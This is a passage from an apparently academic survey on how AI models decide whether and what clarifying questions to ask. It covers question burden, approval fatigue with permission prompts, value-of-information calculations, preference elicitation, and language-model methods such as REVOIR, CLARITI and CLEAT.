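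A well-written question can still waste the user's time. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations between an assistant and a simulated user, and picked the more tiring conversation in each pair. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. A language model also scored how worthwhile each question was. A question was worthwhile only if the task needed the answer, the user could supply it, and the assistant could not find it in the conversation or look it up.

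When two conversations had the same number of questions, annotators found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring in about 74% of the cases where they saw a difference. The length of the questions predicted their choice only 57% of the time, little better than chance. When one conversation had more questions, annotators said its questions were more of a burden 91% of the time, but they found the conversation as a whole more tiring only 62.5% of the time. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they judged how tiring each one looked without having to answer any questions themselves.

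In the shared folder case, then, asking "archive or delete?" is a small burden on a user who hasn't yet said which. It is a bigger burden if the user answered the question last week, or if the answer is already in a note in the folder.

### Less checking after a good question

Good questions have a drawback too, which Zheng and colleagues set out to measure. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision had fixed requirements. The lock, for example, had to be in place within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about matters the requirements left open, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and then gave a recommendation that followed their answers. The other half got a recommendation straight away. In both groups, two of the three recommendations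 broke one of the requirements. One recommendation, for instance, was for a lock that people could install themselves, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
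| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations unchanged when the fault lay in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked them about, compared with 43% when it lay elsewhere. Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted these people's preferences better, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the feeling of having been understood. Nobody had to live with a late lock either, and people might check more carefully when they do. Still, anybody could have found the faults by comparing the recommendation with a short list on the same screen.

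A user who has just answered "archive" may likewise not notice that the assistant archived a file colleagues were still editing. The gain of 1.8 from the answer holds only if the assistant makes no other mistakes, or if the user is as likely to catch them as before.

### Approval without reading

Users are especially likely to stop paying attention to permission requests, because the requests come often and the answer is nearly always yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and explains that people who click "approve" many times gradually stop looking at what they are approving. Users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

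A better test is to plant dangerous commands among harmless ones. Hyrax, a software site, reports that when Anthropic did this, human testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Users do seem to read some requests, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A plan describes the whole job in words, whereas a prompt often shows a single command.

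In the shared folder, even a little inattention makes a permission prompt a bad idea. Suppose the assistant proposes to delete the files and will archive them if the user refuses. A user who reads the prompt answers correctly, which gives a utility of 10. A user who approves without reading gets the deletion, which has an expected utility of −60. If the user approves a fraction f of such prompts without reading them, the expected utility of asking is 10 − 70f, which falls below the 8.2 from archiving without asking once f exceeds about 2.6%. "Archive or delete?" is safer than "May I delete these files?" because the user can't answer it by clicking "approve" out of habit.

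Prompts also fail when they don't contain the information the user needs. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage, and weaknesses in user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the agent had automatic approval, which some users had switched on because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, has agreed to whatever is in that script.

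People who are asked less often do not necessarily answer more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only the cases that an automatic reviewer passed on to them. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

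The group that decided all 18 actions blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. The group with rules saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. When its members were prompted about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Having written rules may have made them feel protected already, though the study did not test this. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals were probably sincere, since nearly everybody was happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight.

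Habitual approval can also mislead an assistant that learns from its user's choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than preference. In the model that Jeon and colleagues use, such a user has a β close to 0, so each approval provides almost no evidence of what the user wants. If the assistant assumes a high β, it will become more certain with each approval of something the user never considered.

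### Whether one number is enough

The value-of-information rule subtracts a single cost from the value of the answer. Zhang and colleagues try to calculate that cost from the questions. Each question adds 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. They convert these units into utility by multiplying by λ, the amount of task success that a user would give up to avoid one unit. They don't set a value for λ, because it differs between users and nobody knows it in advance.

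Their measure covers the user's attention but leaves out other burdens, some of which can't simply be added to it. The harm from delay depends on how long the assistant decides to wait, so the assistant has to choose a deadline along with the question. Users who approve prompts without reading them give less reliable answers, so the estimate of an answer's value should account for this. The habit also builds up, so an unnecessary prompt today can lower the value of a necessary one next week.

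Users can't easily supply these figures. Scerri and colleagues doubted that a typical user could express what they knew as rewards and probabilities, so they gave people a tool for setting firm limits instead. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and one example rule made the agent ask before acting in the five minutes before a meeting. But people don't always want to commit even that far. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), which left most of the decisions for later.

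An assistant may need only a rough estimate of what a question costs. When the Electric Elves team varied the costs in Friday's model, the plans hardly changed near the values in use, although in other ranges a small change in cost changed them a lot. For the shared folder, the assistant needs to know only whether asking would cost more or less than 1.8, so a rough estimate is enough unless the true cost is close to 1.8.

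## Choosing which question to ask

The request to clear the shared folder leaves one important thing unclear, so the assistant has only one question to consider. "Book a flight to London" leaves several things unclear, and few users would answer a question about each, so the assistant needs a way to choose between questions.

### A belief over weights

Bayesian preference elicitation is a family of methods for making this choice. It describes what the user wants by a utility function of known form but unknown weights. For a flight x, this might be

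U(x; w) = w₁ × cheapness + w₂ × convenience of the departure time + w₃ × directness,

where each feature is a score from 0 to 1 and the weights w measure how much this user cares about each one. The intent θ is now the set of weights. The assistant starts with a belief over the possible weights, updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer, and picks the question with the highest value of information. If every flight on offer is direct, a question about layovers is worth nothing, however unsure the assistant is about w₃.

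*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies this approach to prenatal testing. Two tests could detect conditions such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raised it more. The best choice depends on how a woman weighs these outcomes, yet the usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

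The classic way to measure such utilities is the standard gamble. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. To place another outcome on this scale, an interviewer offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Someone who finds the two equally good at p = 0.8 values the outcome at 0.8. The interviewer normally varies p until the person's choice switches, then starts again with the next outcome. The prenatal model had 108 outcomes, far too many for one interview.

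Chajewska and colleagues' program started instead from a belief learned from other women's utilities, and repeated these steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current belief.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. The program draws many possible utility functions from the belief and averages how far the strategy falls short of the best one for each.
3. Stop if that loss is below a set threshold. Otherwise, ask the gamble with the highest value of information and update the belief.

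Since p can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible gambles. But the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line when plotted against the utility of a single outcome, and the best strategy changes only where two lines cross. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable gamble always has p at one of these crossings, so the program has to check only a limited number of gambles.

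They tested the program on the utilities of 51 pregnant women, learning the belief from four fifths of the women and testing it on the rest. The program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its advice fell short of the ideal by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold raised the average to between 5.9 and 9 questions and cut the shortfall to 0.015 or less. The program took its answers from utilities the women had given for an earlier study, so the test included no live interviews and none of the contradictory answers a woman might give in one.

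### Allowing for mistaken answers

To learn from real users, an assistant needs a model of how often they choose the wrong answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, compare two common models. In the constant model, every wrong option has the same small probability, regardless of the stakes. In the logistic model, the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(γ × utility). Jeon and colleagues apply the same rule to human choices in general, but write β instead of γ.

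Under the logistic model, people are most likely to choose the worse option when the options are close in value, so the mistake matters little. With γ = 3, someone choosing between items worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 95% of the time. Between items worth 1 and 0.99, the choice is almost a coin toss, but a wrong pick loses only 0.01. The expected loss is greatest when the difference in value is between these extremes, but for two options it never exceeds about 0.28/γ, or 0.09 here.

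The logistic model suits a user weighing up two similar flights, but not a slip of the finger or an assistant that takes "get rid of them" to mean "delete them", because these errors are no rarer when the stakes are high. In the shared folder, where a wrong deletion is 100 worse than archiving, the chance of a mistaken answer would be practically zero under the logistic model, so the constant model is safer there.

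The time a user takes to answer is also evidence of what they want. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) builds on the observation that people compare two options faster when the options differ more in value, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. A deployed assistant can't rely on this without knowing what the user was doing, because a user may reply slowly after being away or approve quickly without reading the prompt.

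### Asking by offering a choice

Suppose that two types of user are equally common and an assistant can recommend one of three items:

| Item | Type 1 | Type 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the assistant can't ask, it should recommend c. If it asks "a or b?", the answer reveals the user's type, and the assistant can recommend an item that scores 10. The question is worth 10 − 6 = 4, even though c isn't one of the options. No question can be worth more, because no item scores above 10 for any user.

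Asking "a or c?" would reveal the type equally well, since a type 2 user prefers c to a. But the two questions lead to different results if the user takes the item they choose. Every user gets 10 from a choice between a and b. If the choice is between a and c, type 1 users get 10 and type 2 users get 6, for an average of 8. A shortlist of the items with the highest individual scores would have to include c, so it would be worse than a shortlist of a and b.

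Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that if users answer without mistakes, the best shortlist of a given length is also a best set of items to offer when asking "Which of these do you prefer?" The proof compares a set's value as a question with its value as a shortlist.

- A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist, because the assistant can always recommend the item the user picked.
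- Take any question, and replace each option with the item the assistant would recommend if the user chose that option. "a or c?" becomes "a or b?". A user who picks freely from the new set does at least as well as one who accepts the recommendation. The new set is therefore worth at least as much as a shortlist as the old one was as a question.

Therefore, no question can be better than the best shortlist. This still holds if mistakes occur at a constant rate, except that the best shortlist may have fewer options than the limit allows. If mistakes follow a logistic model, the best shortlist may be worse than the best question, but by at most about 0.28/γ for two options.

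An assistant that books flights can therefore show two well-chosen flights instead of asking how much the user minds layovers, and the user can end the conversation by booking one. It also never needs to ask about imaginary flights. The best shortlist is also easier to compute than the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that, for a database of 506 items, an exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best shortlist. Building the shortlist one item at a time took less than a second and did almost as well in their simulations.

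The theorem's measure of a question's value leaves out the time the user spends comparing items and assumes no further questions will follow. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulation with 187 student rentals, it took roughly 10 to 15 questions, each offering two rentals, to find a simulated user's favourite.

### Looking more than one question ahead

An assistant that values each question as if it were the last may ask nothing when it should ask twice. Suppose it is buying train tickets for two colleagues, each equally likely to want the morning or the evening train. It should buy a group ticket if they want the same train and two single tickets if they don't. The right purchase scores 10 and the wrong one scores 0.

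Without asking, the assistant has an even chance of being right, so its expected utility is 5. Learning what one colleague wants doesn't change that chance, so either answer alone is worth 0. Both answers together raise expected utility to 10, so they are worth 5. If each question lowers utility by 1, the assistant should ask both and end up with 8. A myopic assistant, which looks only one question ahead, sees no gain from either question, so it asks neither and buys a ticket at random.

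Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, solves this by planning the whole conversation. Electric Elves' Friday used a Markov decision process, in which the system always knows what state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the system can't see the state and gets only signals about it, so it has to plan with beliefs. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, and the signals are the user's answers, which may be wrong. A question costs something and changes the belief, while a final decision ends the process. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the value of a belief b is

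V*(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ Σ P(y | q) V*(b_y) − c(q) ] },

where V(b) is again the value of acting now and c(q) is the cost of question q. The myopic rule has V inside the sum where this one has V*, which amounts to assuming that the assistant will act straight after the answer. For the train tickets, V* is 9 after one answer, because the assistant can pay 1 for the other answer and then score 10. Before any answer it is 9 − 1 = 8, which beats the 5 from buying at once.

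A safe option makes the problem more likely. In one of Boutilier's examples, six outcomes form a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes are worth about 0.95 each to the user, and the other four about 0.05 each. Each pair of neighbours has a decision that leads to one of the two at random, and a seventh decision leads to a safe outcome worth about 0.75. If the system learns that the user loves a particular outcome, two pairs are still possible. Choosing the right pair is worth 0.95 and the wrong one 0.5, so a guess is worth about 0.73 on average, less than the safe outcome. The myopic method therefore asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome. Two or three questions would identify the pair and gain about 0.2, before subtracting 0.02 for each question.

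Planning this far ahead takes a lot of computing, because the system needs a value for every belief it might reach. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, Boutilier's program ran for more than three hours on a computer of the time. The finished plan took only hundredths of a second to use. But the program had to approximate the values, and it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

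There are less demanding remedies. An assistant can combine the two questions into one, "Which train does each of them want?", and compare the full gain of 5 with the burden of a single message. Choosing questions by information gain would also have worked here, since each answer supplies one bit about the colleagues' wishes even if it doesn't yet affect the purchase. Myopic questioning often does well enough too. Chajewska and colleagues' program looked only one question ahead and still gave nearly ideal advice, because single answers could change which test it recommended.

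### Deciding without probabilities

Chajewska and colleagues could learn from other women's records, but an assistant with a new user and an unusual request may only be able to guess which intents are likely. Minimax regret lets it choose an action without that guess. An action's regret is how much worse it does than the best action for that user. For each action, the assistant finds the largest regret over all the utility functions the user might have, then takes the action for which this maximum is smallest.

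For the items above, a and b each have a maximum regret of 10, because the user may be the wrong type. Item c has a maximum regret of 4, so the assistant recommends c. Asking "a or b?" would reduce the maximum regret to 0.

The method needs only limits on what the user might want, such as "price matters more to this user than departure time". *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues) applies it to products with many possible configurations, and *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) uses it to choose standard gambles. The method also guarantees that, if the limits are correct, the user cannot lose more than the maximum regret, whereas a small expected loss still allows a very large loss for an individual user.

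The drawback of minimising maximum regret is that an unlikely intent counts as much as a likely one. In the shared folder, archiving has a maximum regret of 6 and deleting has one of 100, so the assistant would archive the files even if it were 99% sure that the user wanted them deleted. It would also ask too often. If asking lowers utility by 2, its maximum regret is 2, which is less than the 6 for archiving, so the assistant would ask however sure it was that the user wanted the files archived. If it maximised expected utility instead, it would archive them without asking even if it were only 70% sure.

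In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations with the 187 rentals and three options per question, the program was already recommending the best rental after about 25 questions. The maximum regret didn't reach zero until about 35, so the last ten questions served only to guarantee that the recommendation was right.

Mistaken answers are a more serious problem. After each answer, the method rules out every utility function that disagrees with it, so one mistake can permanently rule out the true one. If a type 1 user clicks b by accident, they get an item worth 0, even though the calculated maximum regret is zero. A Bayesian assistant that allows for mistakes would only lower the probability of type 1, and later answers could raise it again. If mistakes are independent and occur in 12% of answers, the lowest rate in the product-search experiment, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about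 28%.

### Comparisons, ratings and open questions

The wording of a question limits what the answer can reveal:

| Form | Example | What it reveals | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "The direct flight or the cheaper one?" | Which option is better, but not by how much | Weighing two options at once |
| Rating | "How good is this flight, from 1 to 10?" | How strongly the user feels, on a personal scale | Judging one option against an imagined scale |
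| Open question | "What matters to you in this flight?" | Potentially anything, including unexpected wishes | Composing a reply, which the assistant must interpret |

In the shared folder, the assistant needs to know how much better one option is than the other. A user who says that archiving is better than deleting has not said whether a wrong deletion would be a nuisance or a disaster. A standard gamble would reveal this, but people find gambles hard and need training to answer them.

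Ratings can take less effort than comparisons, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes, and the usefulness of a comparison depends heavily on which items it pairs. The evidence on time is mixed. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them, though they found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people spent more time on a list than on a single item, but less time per item. They also went through more rounds when they saw one item at a time.

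An assistant can combine several forms of question. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a realistic setting in which mixing ratings and comparisons gives more accurate results than either alone, for the same budget. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among several forms by scoring each candidate question on how much it should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the options. A language model converts free-text replies into evidence about the same weights. With simulated investors, the system recommended better portfolios than earlier methods in the first few turns, but mixing forms made the later recommendations less stable. The team also found that picking the highest-scoring question each time can favour forms whose predicted gains are large but seldom achieved.

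A question reveals nothing if the user ignores it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore adjusts the information gain of each question for the chance of getting a reply. The same adjustment applies to the value of information. If the user answers "archive or delete?" only half the time, and the assistant archives the files when it gets no reply, the question is worth 0.9 instead of 1.8, before counting the delay.

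Only an open question can reveal an intent that is missing from the assistant's list, such as handing the files over to another team, unless the user volunteers it. "What should happen to these files?" might reveal it, but that question takes more effort to answer than "archive or delete?" and the answer is easier to misread. Asking "archive, delete, or something else?" is a compromise that takes little extra effort.

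### Whether users have settled weights to report

All these methods assume that the user has fixed weights and that the user's answers reflect them, perhaps with errors. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) makes the strictest version of this assumption, that the user has one true utility function and answers without error.

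Chajewska and colleagues point out that in real interviews, different techniques produce very different utilities for the same person, and many people answer inconsistently even after training. The order in which an interviewer varies the probability p in a standard gamble also affects the result. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct their preferences while deciding, and they treat the utility function as a convenience. They argue that a system still has to discover what the user prefers, whether the user already had the preference or has just formed it.

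That reply is reasonable if a preference stays fixed once the user has formed it. It doesn't address order effects or questions that create the preference they ask about. Models of noisy answers treat mistakes as random, so they average out over enough answers. An order effect pushes every answer in the same direction, so each question makes the assistant more confident in an estimate that a different order would not have produced.

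One defence is to avoid questions that require a precise answer. People's answers are least reliable near the point where two options seem equally good, and a decision seldom depends on knowing exactly where that point is. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gambles that Chajewska and colleagues' program chose were on average 0.21 away from that point, and the opening gamble was 0.41 away.

An unsettled weight may also affect some decisions and not others. Suppose the user has never thought about how annoying leftover copies would be, so the payoff for archiving files they wanted deleted could be anywhere from 0 to 8, depending on how the assistant asks. If there is a 70% chance that the user wants archiving, archiving is far better than deleting across the whole range. But the value of asking "archive or delete?" is 0.3 × (10 − payoff), which falls from 3 to 0.6 as the payoff rises. If asking lowers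 utility by 1, the assistant knows it should archive if it doesn't ask, but not whether it should ask.

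## How language-model assistants estimate the value of a question

The program that advised on prenatal tests started from other women's recorded utilities, and Boutilier's planner started from a complete list of outcomes and decisions. An assistant clearing out a shared folder has neither. Its user's wishes may take the form of a sentence, such as "archive everything except the drafts", rather than a set of weights. Recent methods keep the formula for the value of information and use a language model to supply its inputs: the possible intents, their probabilities, the user's likely replies, and often the score of each action.

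### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method REVOIR, for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It uses an ordinary language model and needs no training. In the version for factual questions, the assistant goes through five steps before each message:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes up to five sentences, each describing something the user might want. If two readings call for the same answer, it merges them.
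2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits everything the user has said. Each score divided by the total becomes that intent's probability.
3. It drafts a reply that suits this belief and scores the draft against each intent. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
4. It writes five candidate questions. For each question, it plays a user with each intent in turn and writes that user's answer. After each answer it updates the belief, drafts a new reply and scores it. The weighted average of these scores is the value of acting after the question.
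5. It subtracts the cost of the words involved. If the best question still beats acting now, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it acts.

For the shared folder, the model might write "The user wants the files archived" and "The user wants the files deleted", and score them 7 and 3. Dividing each score by their sum gives the probabilities used so far, 0.7 and 0.3. The model would then answer as each user in turn, writing "archive them" and "delete them", and choose the right action each time. If its scores for the actions matched the payoffs in the table, it would estimate a value of 10 for asking and 8.2 for acting now.

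The cost depends on word budgets, one for what the user is willing to read in a message and one for what they are willing to write. A message within its budget is free. A longer one costs

(words − budget) / budget,

so a message of twice the budget costs 1, as much as a perfect reply is worth. With the budgets in the main tests, 100 words to read and 50 to write, a question of 150 words costs 0.5 and a question of ten words costs nothing. This discourages long questions but not frequent short ones, and it ignores interruption and delay, which did the most damage in Electric Elves.

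The theorem about free information assumes that the assistant finds the best action after every answer, but a language model only drafts a few candidates and picks one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculated a limit on the resulting loss. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that each draft has at least an 80% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible score. With K independent drafts, the expected shortfall is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᴷ, which is 0.24 for one draft and just over 0.05 for five. If the answer to a free question is expected to raise the best achievable score by more than this limit, asking is guaranteed to improve the assistant's expected score. The tests on factual questions used a single draft, so the guarantee applied only when the answer was expected to be very useful.

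### How REVOIR performed when acting ended the task

The first test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*?", a story filmed several times. One language model played a user who had a particular meaning in mind, and another scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
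|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Reword the correct answer, given in advance | 0 | 0.619 |

On this model, REVOIR's main benefit was halving the number of questions while keeping correctness about the same. To do this, it used about four times as much text internally as plain prompting, which takes computing time but not the user's time. Sampling 20 prompted responses and taking a vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting.

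With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than any of the prompted versions. Raising the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before replying, did not steadily improve the prompted versions. Above the "low" setting, they asked very few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

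Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the questioning methods by answering immediately. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The scoring didn't penalise length, so a list that covered every meaning did well. Such an answer is a safe action, like archiving in the shared folder, and leaves little to gain from asking a question. This works for facts that a user can skim, but not when the assistant must choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting a file or keeping it.

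The second test was the simulated kitchen, where REVOIR had matched an assistant that always asked. An action here is a whole breakfast, so the scoring takes longer. The model writes a plan, predicts how the kitchen will look afterwards, and checks each possible preference against that prediction. The belief assigns a separate probability to each of 16 preferences, such as "drinks coffee with milk".

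| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 34% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 43–44% | 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows every preference | 66% | 0 |

Two of these methods rely on training. STaR-GATE, from 2024, was an early attempt to teach a model to ask questions, favouring those whose answers raised the probability of a response tailored to the user. On the kitchen tasks, it did no better than the same model without that training. Reflection-DPO trains a model to ask the questions that would have helped it imitate a teacher with access to the user's preferences. REVOIR, with examples of other users in its prompt, beat Reflection-DPO by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions.

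Each question in the kitchen task lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. With so small a penalty, REVOIR must have stopped after about two questions because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing. REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask everything before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask as they went. But the setup also favoured REVOIR by using Llama-3.1-70B for both the user and REVOIR's imagined users, which probably made its forecasts of the replies better than they would be for a person.

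### A simpler calculation, and confidence thresholds

Dong and colleagues published a simpler method eight months earlier, in January 2026. Their assistant starts with fixed lists of intents, actions and questions, and each question has a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. The model outputs a probability for each intent and estimates how likely each answer would be if that intent were correct. To estimate how an answer would change the intent probabilities, the assistant adds the imagined question and answer to the conversation and has the model output the probabilities again. The method applies the same penalty to every question.

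The designer, rather than the model, sets the payoffs, so the stakes enter the calculation directly. In the guessing games, guessing the disease correctly scored ten times as much as guessing the animal correctly, and the assistant kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rival method had stopped.

That rival was a confidence threshold, which many assistants use. The assistant asks questions until the model's stated confidence in its best action passes a set level. Such a rule needs no payoffs and no imagined answers, but someone has to choose the level. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings of their rival rules and kept the best for each cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the guessing games came out like this:

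| Cost of a question | Best rival rule | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best rule changed as the penalty for asking a question increased, whereas the value-of-information method only needed the new penalty as an input. Across the guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

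The last two rows show where the value-of-information method lost. With a question penalty of 0.20, it scored below 0, which is what an assistant that asked nothing scored. With accurate estimates, it should on average have done at least as well as asking nothing. It probably overestimated the value of its questions, an error that matters little when the penalty is small.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that thresholds also need tuning for each model. They tested a rule under which the assistant stops asking once its belief about the user's intent is concentrated enough, on a scale from 0 (all intents equally likely) to 1 (certainty). On the same set of questions, the best threshold was 0.85 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Llama-3.1-70B. A developer who switched models without changing the threshold could get an assistant that asked far too much or hardly at all.

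### Training a model to ask useful questions

Both methods repeat the calculation at every turn, and REVOIR generates up to 25 possible answers each time. A developer can instead train a model so that it tends to ask valuable questions without calculating their value during the conversation.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated the value of questions about software repairs. Their model, CLARITI, reads a bug report and asks questions before a separate coding agent starts work. To find out which information mattered, they removed details from real bug reports and had the agent try to fix the bugs. Over 700 attempts, its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several factors, to estimate how much each type of detail contributed. Descriptions of the error, such as a crash message, contributed most, though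 the margins of error were too wide to be sure of the order.

Training rewarded a set of questions for four qualities, with equal weight:

- The bug report doesn't already contain the answers.
- The questions are specific to this bug and don't repeat one another.
- The user can answer them, which the researchers took to mean that the original, complete report contains the answer.
- They ask for the types of detail that contributed most to success.

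A set that failed an early check got no credit for later ones. In decision-theory terms, the third quality stands in for the chance of getting an answer, and the last for the gain from that answer.

On 250 vague bug reports, the results were:

| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

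The gap between CLARITI and GPT-5 is only three bugs, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It also asked a larger share of its questions about the error itself, where they were more useful (26%, compared with 10% for GPT-5). For a bug report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, a question few people who report bugs could answer.

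Even so, users could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, about the same share as for GPT-5. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by cluttering what it has to read. But that change lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, so clutter is unlikely to explain the whole drop in success.

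CLARITI's weights are averages over many bugs, so a crash message gets the same weight whether it would be decisive or useless for a particular bug. Rewarding the model directly for bugs fixed would avoid this, but the researchers judged that it would take too much compute, because every training step would require complete runs of the coding agent.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, accept that expense. They stop a simulated conversation at some point and continue it several times, with the same hidden goal for the user. In some runs the assistant asks a particular question first, and in others it just carries on. The value of the question is

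average score after asking − average score after carrying on.

The assistant may ask further questions in either kind of run, so the difference measures what this particular question added. A small predictor learns to estimate these differences from many conversations. In use, the assistant asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

This measures what the answer is worth to the assistant as it actually behaves, whereas the standard calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker. In the shared-folder example, an assistant that misreads 5% of answers and trusts them all scores 6.4 if it asks and 8.2 if it doesn't, so the measured value of "archive or delete?" would be about −1.8 instead of 1.8. The predictor would learn this negative value, and the assistant would not ask until it had learned to read the answers.

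For that reason, Huang and colleagues train the assistant and the predictor together. When they froze the predictor after its first round of training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in six test settings.

The measurements are noisy because each point usually has only two runs without a question, two with a question the predictor favours, and one with another question. If runs are independent and a task succeeds half the time, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the difference between the average scores of two pairs of runs has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single comparison therefore provides very little information about a question's value, and the predictor has to learn from many of them.

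Using the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had a higher average score than 13 other methods in all ten test settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method. In customer service for a telecoms company, the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs (24.9% compared with 24.2%). Much of the gain came from training the assistant, which still scored 59.5% on travel planning without the predictor.

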